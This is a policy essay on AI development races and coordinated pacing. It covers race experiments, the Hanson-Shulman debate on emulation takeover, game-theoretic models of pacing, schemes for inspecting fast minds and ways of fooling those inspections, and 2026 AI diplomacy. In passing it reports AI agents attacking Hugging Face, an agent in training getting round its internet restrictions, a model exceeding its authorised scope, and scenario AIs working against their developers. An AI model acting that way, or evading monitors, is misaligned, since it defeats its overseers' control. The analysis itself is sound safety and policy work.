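*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) directly tested how people behave in such a race. Online participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Unsafe development also paid more in the round itself. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6.

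The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had made the most progress won 100 units, worth £2. The winner could then lose everything in a setback, and the chance of that rose with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe. For a winner who had always played Unsafe, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the highest risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general appetite for risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction.

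The finding in the title comes from analyses that the researchers chose later. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate is barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out the participant's first-round choice. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead played Unsafe more. The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. The odds that the participant would choose Unsafe were almost twice as high when that move was Unsafe.

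This is weak evidence that a lead makes people careful, and better evidence that people copy a reckless opponent. The experiment also had no equivalent of a team far ahead, because a player who gained half a step could lose it in the next round and nobody knew when the game would end. Still, if being behind does tempt people to take risks, a team that openly moves ahead might make its rivals more dangerous while it is consulting.

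### Could the first emulation project take over?

Hanson and Shulman argued about this in 2008 blog posts that Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later reprinted in a book-length debate. Both assumed that some project would eventually make an emulation that worked but was expensive to run, but they disagreed about what the project would do next.

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. News of the first success would bring in enormous investment. Since he could not imagine many different ways to do it, he thought the leader could hardly be much more than a year ahead. The leader's main task would then be to make the emulation cheaper. A few large savings would be easy to find, but most progress would come from many small improvements, which would get harder to find.

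Hanson thought the project would start selling emulations as soon as they cost less than the workers they replaced, because the income would be irresistible even if sales led to leaks. Buyers and regulators might take months or years to adjust. Another firm might be better at cutting costs or dealing with suppliers, and overtake the project. The project's owners might become very rich, and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the industrial revolution. But without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, he did not see how one project could take over.

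In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman replied that the project's product is also its research staff. Once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire, the project can copy its best people instead of recruiting, and only hardware limits its progress. He described the process with three quantities. Let s be the stock of knowledge, counted in years of research, h the amount of hardware, and e(s) the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, given that knowledge. (This e has nothing to do with enmity.) Knowledge then grows at the rate

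ds/dt = h × e(s)

If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If efficiency rises only with the square root of knowledge, growth slows, and knowledge increases with the square of time. If efficiency rises faster than knowledge, each doubling takes less time than the last. More hardware speeds up growth in all three cases, and Shulman thought that a large enough jump in hardware would set off an explosion of improvement. A government could supply the hardware by giving the project much of the computing power in the country's data centres, enough for millions of copies. A private project could quietly earn the money for hardware by selling its emulations' work online, although he expected governments to seize the technology if they found out.

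The disagreement depends on how quickly improvements run out. Hanson expects easy savings followed by hard ones, which resembles the square-root case, while Shulman's conclusion holds only if improvements keep coming as the workforce grows a thousandfold. Neither had data on emulations, and nobody has any now. Shulman answered Hanson's point about leaks by arguing that a project able to copy its own staff has less need to sell anything or to hire outsiders who might talk.

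Hanson's more modest forecast may be the more encouraging one for consultation. A one-year lead would leave time for 182 two-day polls, or for two three-month assemblies and 91 polls. But it would come early, when emulations are still costly and perhaps slow, and before the team faces most of the decisions that would call for consultation. In Shulman's version, the lead becomes decisive only if the project uses it for research, and its members may not be the ones who decide. A government that has taken over an emulation programme for national security reasons seems unlikely to hold a public assembly about it.

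### Leads and pauses among AI developers

AI developers are the closest thing to a real case, and none of them seems to be far ahead. The firm Artificial Analysis ranks AI models on a range of tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on its index with 53 points on 7 September 2026, according to its *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. By 29 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. These scores can't be converted into days of lead, and they cover only released models. OpenAI was holding back a newer model at the time, so neither company could learn from the public ranking where it really stood.

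In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the reasoning in Bostrom's six-month example. The commitment to pause is therefore weakest in a close race, where the danger is highest in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Somebody also has to judge whether a lead is significant, and a developer that can't see its rivals' unreleased models may not be able to tell.

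Both companies nevertheless paused some work in 2026 with rivals close behind. In July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, OpenAI paused again after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

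These pauses count against the strictest form of the race argument, in which a developer with close rivals can never stop. They are weaker evidence that a developer would stop to consult. Each pause followed an incident or a worrying test result, so the companies had their own reasons to be careful, as the winner does in the race model. They stopped only part of their work, and because their August pauses overlapped, neither could work at full capacity throughout the other's pause. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run. Two weeks is a short interruption for companies working at human speed, but at a speed-up of 1,000 it would give a rival that kept going 38 subjective years to work.

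## Agreements among developers to keep a common pace

A rule that delays every team by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged. The affordability condition assumed rivals that never wait, so each day of waiting took a day off the team's lead. Suppose instead that a common rule, meaning a limit on speed that binds every developer at once, also holds the rivals back for m days. The team then stays ahead while

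n × t × b − m < L

Two-day polls on all 1,200 decisions in the worked example take 2,400 days. If the rule also delays every rival by 2,400 days, even a team with a one-day lead can run every poll without losing that lead.

The rule could cap everyone's average speed at 15 times human speed without mentioning polls, because a team that polls on every decision averages about that speed. The team could think at 1,000 times human speed for 44 minutes and then wait two days for the poll results, while rivals that didn't want to consult anyone could comply by running slowly. If only that team adopted the cap, m would be zero, and every poll would use up part of its lead as before.

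An agreement on a common pace is hard to keep because each team would gain by speeding up while the others obeyed. Two working papers from the autumn of 2026 examine how strong that temptation is. Both are about AI companies, but their reasoning would also apply to emulation projects with similar incentives.

### When two firms would choose a safe pace

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing as fast as it can), and its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. This threshold might represent the state of research on controlling AI, or how well institutions have prepared.

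A disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and it can then happen at any time. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or grows as the leader's capability rises further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing systems remain unsafe until the threshold rises to their level.

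Each unit of progress raises a firm's own profit by α and lowers its rival's by a smaller amount, β. If both firms race instead of keeping level with the threshold, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm slows to the threshold's speed while the other races regardless, the slower firm gives up growth of (1 − g)α. This loss doesn't include β because the rival's progress reduces the slower firm's profit by the same amount either way.

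These two quantities are the cutoffs in the main result. Because the hazard may rise during a race, the model uses an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

- **Low hazard (below 0.5).** Racing pays even when both firms do it. It is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone, and firms that start level on the threshold won't keep to a safe pace permanently.
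- **Middle hazard (0.5 to 1).** Racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- **High hazard (above 1).** A firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races. Pacing is still an equilibrium and racing no longer is.

An agreement can help most in the middle range. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, permanent pacing from a tie is worth 0.4 to each firm per unit of its current profit, while racing is worth about 0.345, so both firms prefer pacing. But in the paper's example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, then resumes racing once the rival catches up, gets only about 0.340, slightly less than if it had never slowed down. Each firm would therefore pace without being forced to if it had reason to believe the other would too.

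When one firm is ahead, the pacing equilibrium has the follower race until it catches up. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The best distance may be zero, in which case the leader pauses immediately. If safety is too far behind, the leader prefers to race forever, because by waiting it would lose growth and part of its lead while the danger continued. Two level firms also pause when they are slightly above the threshold and race when they are far above it. Developers who want a pact of this kind should therefore make it early.

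Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. In the low range, pacing still fails even if firms can respond to each other's past behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms in this range are also impatient enough, racing is the only possible outcome when they start tied at the threshold.

In the model, firms hold back because a disaster would cost them money. A team that ignores ordinary people may wrong them without losing anything itself, so its effective hazard for that kind of harm is close to zero. Such teams would not keep a slow pace for the public's sake unless someone enforced it. If they kept a slow pace for their own safety, though, there would still be time for consultation.

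### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the middle range, a threat can sustain the agreement. Each firm keeps to the safe pace as long as the other appears to, and races forever once it sees a departure. The threat is weaker if a departure takes time to notice. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that each firm deploys a new model only after a fixed lag, and that its rival can't see the model until then. A firm that secretly starts racing gains 1 − g units of extra capability for every unit of time in the lag. Once the rival responds, it can match the firm's speed but can't close the gap.

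With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.61 units of time. If the lag is longer, firms gain by cheating. In the low range, they gain by cheating however short the lag is. In the high range, pacing can hold with a lag of any length, since firms have reason to slow down anyway.

The model's unit of time has no fixed length. If one unit were a year for companies working at human speed, they could tolerate about seven months of secrecy. If everything in the model, including safety progress and the companies' impatience, ran 1,000 times as fast, they could tolerate only about five hours.

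Firms may therefore gain by promising to reveal their internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest doing this through an outside evaluator embedded in the company, such as METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do.

### Three racing laboratories and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much a common rule might slow the race. The model covers a "takeoff period" from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake.

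When three laboratories race, they spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months and the chance is about 6%. The extra 51 months would allow about 775 two-day polls or 17 three-month assemblies, one after another, and no laboratory would fall behind by holding them.

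The gap arises because racing laboratories demand much more in return for a delay. Hazard adds up over the period, and a total of 0.12, for example, means a chance of catastrophe of about 11%. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total by 0.0025, which just compensates for having to wait longer for the rewards. A racing laboratory accepts the month only if it lowers the total by at least

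N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 0.083, or 33 times the common rule's figure. The N × r part is three times the common rule's 0.0025 because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The rest comes from the contest for the prize, which a common rule removes because somebody will win the prize whatever the pace.

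Laboratories race more intensely as their number grows. Two laboratories finish in about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the maximum in the model, and finish in under 15 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe. These figures assume that adding laboratories does not by itself add danger when all keep the same pace. If each laboratory brings its own danger, they may race less intensely as their number grows, but the overall risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five laboratories.

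Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule binding all three. If only one adopts the coordinated pace, the other two lower their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop only 27% as large as the rule would achieve. The other two remain dangerous and still have a prize to win. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, because each could gain by speeding up again.

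The best common rule is also far stricter than "pacing" suggests, leaving less than a thousandth of each laboratory's computing power for capability research. A smaller cut has little effect because the number of computers keeps growing. Halving the research share, for example, delays the end of the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22. If the rule is allowed to delay arrival by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

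Gan finds one way to reach the coordinated pace without limiting anyone's research. If every laboratory published every capability finding immediately, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each laboratory's research would then affect the danger and the arrival date in the same proportion, so it would weigh them as the common rule does. This is compatible with Bostrom's argument that openness makes races closer, because his argument concerns partial openness, which brings teams level but still lets them gain by moving first.

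In practice, publication would fall short of the ideal because findings come out late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what appears. Emulation projects would face a further difficulty, since much of their advantage might lie in scans of their best workers, who could reasonably refuse to have those scans published.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to Gan's model. They are judgments that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made in a worked example. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets κ so that they do. The model can therefore estimate what a common rule would change if laboratories raced this fast, but it can't show that they would.

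The table shows what happens when the assumed length of the takeoff period varies and κ stays at its original value.

| Assumed takeoff at a 50% research share | Racing | Common rule | Chance of catastrophe, racing | Chance of catastrophe, common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 7 months | 63 months | 77% | 9.8% |
| 12 months | 9 months | 65 months | 79% | 7.9% |
| 18 months | 18 months | 69 months | 75% | 5.8% |
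| 24 months | 26 months | 74 months | 70% | 4.8% |
| 36 months | 39 months | 84 months | 66% | 3.8% |

The common rule takes more than twice as long as racing in every row. Its benefit depends more on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the original case. If the chance at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes laboratories choose the assumed research share, because discounting and their disregard for each other's losses would already push them past it.

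The most important assumption is that people learn about safety as time passes. In the original case, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Without this learning, delay would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow the laboratories down.

Accelerated teams might do much of their safety research at accelerated speed, and a cap on speed would then slow that research too. A cap makes more sense where safety depends on things that take calendar time, such as long physical tests or ordinary people coming to understand what is happening.

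### Inspecting teams that think a thousand times faster

At a speed-up of 1,000, a subjective day passes in 86 seconds. A human inspector who spends ten minutes reading a log misses a week of the team's time, and one who goes home for 16 hours misses almost two years. Suppose the common rule caps teams at 15 times human speed and one team secretly runs at 1,000 for a calendar day. It gains 985 subjective days of work over a rival that obeys the cap, and the rival would need about 66 calendar days to do that much work.

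Inspectors working at human speed could still count computers and read electricity meters, because factories and power stations change slowly. Faster minds need more hardware, so a limit on hardware also limits the total amount of thinking. However, a team could pause nine in ten of its members and run the others ten times as fast on the same machines, and the meter might show no difference. Someone would have to watch the software as it ran to catch that.

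Shulman proposes using emulations to monitor such agreements. He imagines two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies of a different original it trusts to be loyal. They agree to restrict a dangerous technology and set up joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. The teams run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. All members can examine what its sensors record, and each has an independent way to alert the outside world.

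The scheme also has to stop inspectors from spying. Their messages must be public, and short enough that they can't easily hide codes. The program regularly returns the inspectors to an earlier saved version, which erases what they have seen. Each country can then admit the other's inspectors without giving away secrets that might help in an attack. Shulman thinks teams of such inspectors could observe every citizen for violations, and that extending the arrangement to more countries could produce a singleton.

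The two sides don't have to trust each other's inspectors, because each needs only one honest copy of its own in every team. This is attractive, but it also makes false alarms easy, since any member who wants to break up the agreement can report a violation that never happened. The joint records would have to be good enough to settle such disputes.

Several of the scheme's assumptions are harder to accept:

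- **Loyalty.** Each state must know what its copies want. Shulman would test them in staged situations and examine their software directly. Hanson's doubts about keeping copies' values identical matter less here, because frequent resets would give the copies little time to change.
- **Control of the hardware.** An open-source program lets everyone check the code, but the inspected state may own the computer it runs on. It could feed the inspectors false data, or pause them for an hour while its own team lived through six weeks. Regular public signals would expose a pause, though perhaps not a convincing forgery.
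- **Memory.** Inspectors who forget everything at each reset can't recognise a violation that develops slowly. They would need a record that outlasts them, and that record would contain some of the secrets the resets are there to protect.
- **Willingness.** The copies must accept deletion as part of the job, like the members of Shulman's superorganisms. A society that refused to delete unwilling minds might have difficulty staffing the teams.
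- **Response.** Fast inspectors could report a violation within minutes. If the governments then took two calendar days to respond, the violator would have another five and a half years to work. The parties would have to settle the penalties in advance or let fast enforcers impose them, so ordinary people would have their say before the agreement and very little during a crisis.

Shulman warns that the same ability to watch everyone could support either a liberal constitution or permanent totalitarian rule. His scheme is probably the best answer to the speed problem so far, but it requires both sides to have emulations, because a state whose rival develops them first would have no inspectors fast enough to send.

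### Proposals and talks in 2026

AI companies have begun to discuss a common pace in public. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of companies developing the most advanced AI signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The news agency ANI reported that his essay had three parts: embedded outside evaluators, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also expressed support. Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but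 they don't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

Neither does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) As Gan describes it, each company is to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties.

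Gan's model gives a rough idea of what better safety work could achieve without a speed limit. If every laboratory put 25% of its computing power into safety, they would still race, putting the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With a common speed limit and the same share of computing power for safety, it would be about 4%.

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold another meeting by November and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious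 enough to warrant using it.

The channel would also need supporting institutions. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first need rules obliging its own developers to disclose serious incidents. After that, the two sides would have to settle how bad an incident must be before one informs the other, and they would probably need technical staff for this work. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, described similar plans for the November talks, including a shared definition of major risks, deadlines for reporting incidents, and consequences for failing to do so.

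On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and for keeping AI under human control.

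Bessent announced the main result the next day. The leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. None of the written statements released after the talks include this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work in practice.

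The leaders' meeting was separate from the official dialogue. An opinion article of 24 November 2026, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the dialogue as due in November. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said both governments had confirmed it for 27 November. Whether it took place, and with what result, is unconfirmed.

None of the commitments the two governments have announced sets a pace for development. The promise about military decisions is the most relevant here, because it would make fast systems wait for slower people before a particular kind of action. A rival's speed would also make that sort of promise harder to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders in wartime could come to rely on the machines' recommendations.

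### Objections to coordinated pacing

Critics of pacing, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Fudenberg and Koh's model is a partial answer, because in its pacing equilibrium the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, and so loses its advantage. A limit based on how far the most advanced systems were ahead of safety could work the same way, but an equal cut in everyone's research would preserve the companies' current ranking, as Gan acknowledges. Gan's finding that fewer laboratories race less hard could also give established companies an excuse to keep newcomers out. The critics' objection is therefore a good reason to base the limit on the gap between capability and safety, and to let newcomers develop freely until they approach that limit.

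Competition law is a separate obstacle, since companies that agree to slow their research are agreeing to compete less. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring, which says that even the accord's promise of regular meetings to set safety standards may raise competition concerns. In reply, Gan points to guidance from the US Department of Justice, which judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason" that weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks regulators can distinguish limits on research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim to have shown that an exemption would be harmless. A limit set by law might avoid much of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than a private agreement. But it would also give them more reason to lobby over the details, which brings back the worry about established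 companies.

The most politically powerful objection is that a country that slows its own developers loses ground to foreign rivals. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent calls American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any talks on cooperation harder.

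An agreement could bind both the United States and China. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries. If so, a high enough danger would give each country a reason to slow down even if the other raced, and a moderate danger would make an agreement possible if each could see what the other was doing. But the governments would have to believe in the danger, and their public positions are hard to read. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

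Developers in a country that is well ahead could also all slow down by less than their lead. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. If such limits give American developers a lead of more than a year, they could all accept a 12-month delay and still be first. In Gan's model, that delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, but the model leaves out the danger from developers abroad, who would still be racing.

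## A short transition

A lead or an agreement on pace has to last only as long as the competition does. If the transition window is short enough, a team might hope to get through it with neither. Three different claims could support that hope:

- Selection has too little time to change which values are common.
- Rivals have too little time to catch up with the leader.
- Ordinary people can have their say once the competition is over.

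Each claim needs its own evidence, because a year might be too short for a rival to catch up but long enough for selection to have a large effect.

### How far selection gets in a year

A simple growth model, again only an illustration, tests the claim about selection. Two groups start at the same size and reinvest what they earn. One consults nobody and doubles in size every d months. The other gives up a share c of its growth rate in order to consult. After T months, the group that doesn't consult is larger by a factor of

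2^(c × T / d)

so its relative size doubles every d/c months. With the monthly doubling that Hanson expects of an emulation economy, and c at 10%, that takes ten months. The table shows how much of the total the consulting group has left.

| Growth given up to consult | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 46% | 40% |
| 10% | 30% | 16% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.02% | about one part in a billion |

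If consulting lowers a group's growth rate by 10%, that group becomes about 1,800 times larger in the first year, while the other group becomes 4,096 times larger. A consulting group that starts with 90% of the total still has 80% after one year, but only 12% after five.

The result depends on the number of doublings in the window, and a year of monthly doublings has as many doublings as 180 years of growth at today's rate. To keep at least a third of the total, the consulting group must hold c at or below d/T, which is about 8% for a one-year window and 4% for a two-year window.

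The size of c is hard to estimate. A team that polls on every decision loses over 98% of its speed, but the factories behind Hanson's growth estimate can keep running during a poll. In the model, the slower group can also keep reinvesting, but at the subsistence wages Shulman describes, a small disadvantage could put it out of business much sooner.

### A thousand years in one calendar year

The main objection to this first claim is that selection depends on the fast minds' subjective time. At a speed-up of 1,000, selection would have 1,000 subjective years to act in one calendar year.

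The growth model partly avoids the objection, because it ties selection to the rate at which factories make hardware. But owners can also reassign the computers they already have. Suppose a firm reviews its staff once each subjective year, or every 8.8 calendar hours, and each review raises the ratio of workers who don't consult to those who do by 1%. After 100 reviews, which take about five weeks, the ratio is 2.7 times its starting value. After a calendar year, it is about 21,000 times its starting value.

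Selection may not need many rounds. If most wages go to copies of 1,000 people, the choice of whom to copy could determine much of what the population values before any gradual process begins.

Hanson expects values to change even during the short emulation era. He thinks that emulations, being poorer than people today, would move back towards the values of farming societies. They would care more about honour, order, religion and work, and less about sharing, leisure and consensus. His forecast rests on poverty as well as selection, but a year or two would be long enough for either to change values.

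The objection is weaker for accelerated teams of ordinary people working through fast AI systems. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about a world in which AIs think 100 times as fast as people. He said that people thinking at normal speed would hold back social change, but that they would also be talking constantly to fast assistants. He therefore expected change that would be very rapid by human standards but would look like rigid tradition to the AIs. Emulations that talk mainly to each other would not be slowed in this way.

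### How speed enlarges a lead

When growth is fast, a short lead in time becomes a large lead in size. If leader and rival both double every d months, a lead of L months makes the leader 2^(L/d) times as large as the rival. In today's economy, a six-month lead makes the leader about 2% larger. With monthly doubling, the same lead makes it 64 times as large.

The ratio stays at 64 in this case, so the rival doesn't fall further behind. It would fall further behind if each doubling took less time than the last. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so that growth would become infinite after 12 months. A rival one month behind starts out about 8% smaller. One month before that point, the leader is twice the rival's size, and one day before it, the leader is 31 times as large.

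Real growth would hit limits before then. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of how AI might speed up its own development, growth levels off at the limits of intelligence. A rival that was still free to work could then catch up, so the leader would have only a short time to turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage.

The same speed leaves less time to consult. In the example with shrinking doublings, every doubling from the eighth onwards takes less than two days, so the leader's situation would change completely during a single poll. With steady monthly doubling, a leader that stopped all work for a three-month assembly would go from 64 times its rival's size to only eight times. Racing may also shorten the window, since Gan's laboratories finish ahead of schedule when the assumed takeoff is a year or less.

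*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, shows how such a decision might look. Its co-author Eli Lifland recounts the story in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). The leading American company goes from automating its programming to superintelligence in about a year, and China, which has stolen its model, is only a few months behind. When the company finds signs that its AIs are working against it, a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. Even in the better of the two endings, the developers have only a few months to change to a safer design and can't be sure it has worked. Lifland says the team tried for some time to write an ending with a longer pause, but had trouble making the international politics realistic.

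Rivals may well be unable to catch up during a short transition, but the leader would still have little freedom, because a rival only has to be close when the leader wants to stop and ask questions.

### What the length of a race does to behaviour

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models how the length of a race affects players' willingness to take precautions. Two players compete over W rounds for a prize, B. A safe player spends a small amount on precautions each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player spends nothing and moves at a higher speed, s, but if it never takes precautions, it loses everything with probability p. Each round also brings a smaller income, b, which the players share in proportion to their speeds. If an unsafe player is found out, it gets no income for that round. The researchers simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever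 does better, and see which behaviour becomes common.

A race counts as short when the prize, divided by the number of rounds, is much larger than a round's income. Two safe players can then each expect about B/2W per round. Two unsafe players can each expect (1 − p)sB/2W, because they finish sooner but may lose it all. Both are better off being safe if

p > 1 − 1/s

But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Adding up what each type earns against both kinds of opponent gives B/2W for the safe player and (1 − p) × 3sB/2W for the unsafe one. Imitation therefore favours safety only if

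p > 1 − 1/(3s)

When unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would do better if all were safe. This range widens as the number of players increases.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and safe players mostly prevail. At a risk of 60%, for example, unsafe players take over in short races but lose out in long ones. When the risk is low, players in long races can be more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take more risks. In a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) find less unsafe behaviour in both short and long races when a few players have far more connections than the rest.

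For a team that skips only consultation, p may be zero, and skipping it is then always the winning strategy in a short race. Being found out makes no difference, because the team loses only that round's income. In a long race, with the income, cost and speed that Han and colleagues use, their payoff formulas favour consultation if a team that skips it has at least a 49% chance per round of being found out and losing that round's income. A short race is therefore bad for voluntary consultation, because customers and the public have no time to punish a team that ignores them.

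However, a race is "short" here if the prize is large relative to ordinary income. An emulation firm that sells its work steadily through 1,000 subjective years may be in a long race even if the race lasts only one calendar year. If the winner takes control of everything, the race is short however many years it lasts.

### Postponing the consultation

The claim that consultation can wait is the most attractive of the three. A delay of a year or two is modest for ordinary people, and once rivals are gone, the team could go through a process as slow as Ireland's without losing any of its lead.

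The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and Will MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), describe a similar order of events on a much larger scale. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophes that could destroy its prospects. It would then spend a period called the "long reflection" working out what kind of future is best before committing to one. They argue that people can correct mistakes about values later, provided that nobody has done anything irreversible, but can't undo extinction.

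The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, follows a similar sequence. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China agree to hold AI at about the level of the best human experts. Before superintelligence is built, researchers use those AIs to solve the technical problem of making more powerful ones trustworthy, while people debate which values the later systems should have and how far those systems should follow governments, the general will or their own search for moral truth.

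One objection is that the winners will have changed by the time they consult. Hanson thinks that minds become less flexible with experience, so emulations would have to retire within a few subjective centuries. At a speed-up of 1,000, three subjective centuries pass in under four months. A team that made a promise at the start of a one-year window might have replaced its whole working staff three times before the promise came due, and the people then in charge might feel no more bound by it than a modern government does by a medieval treaty.

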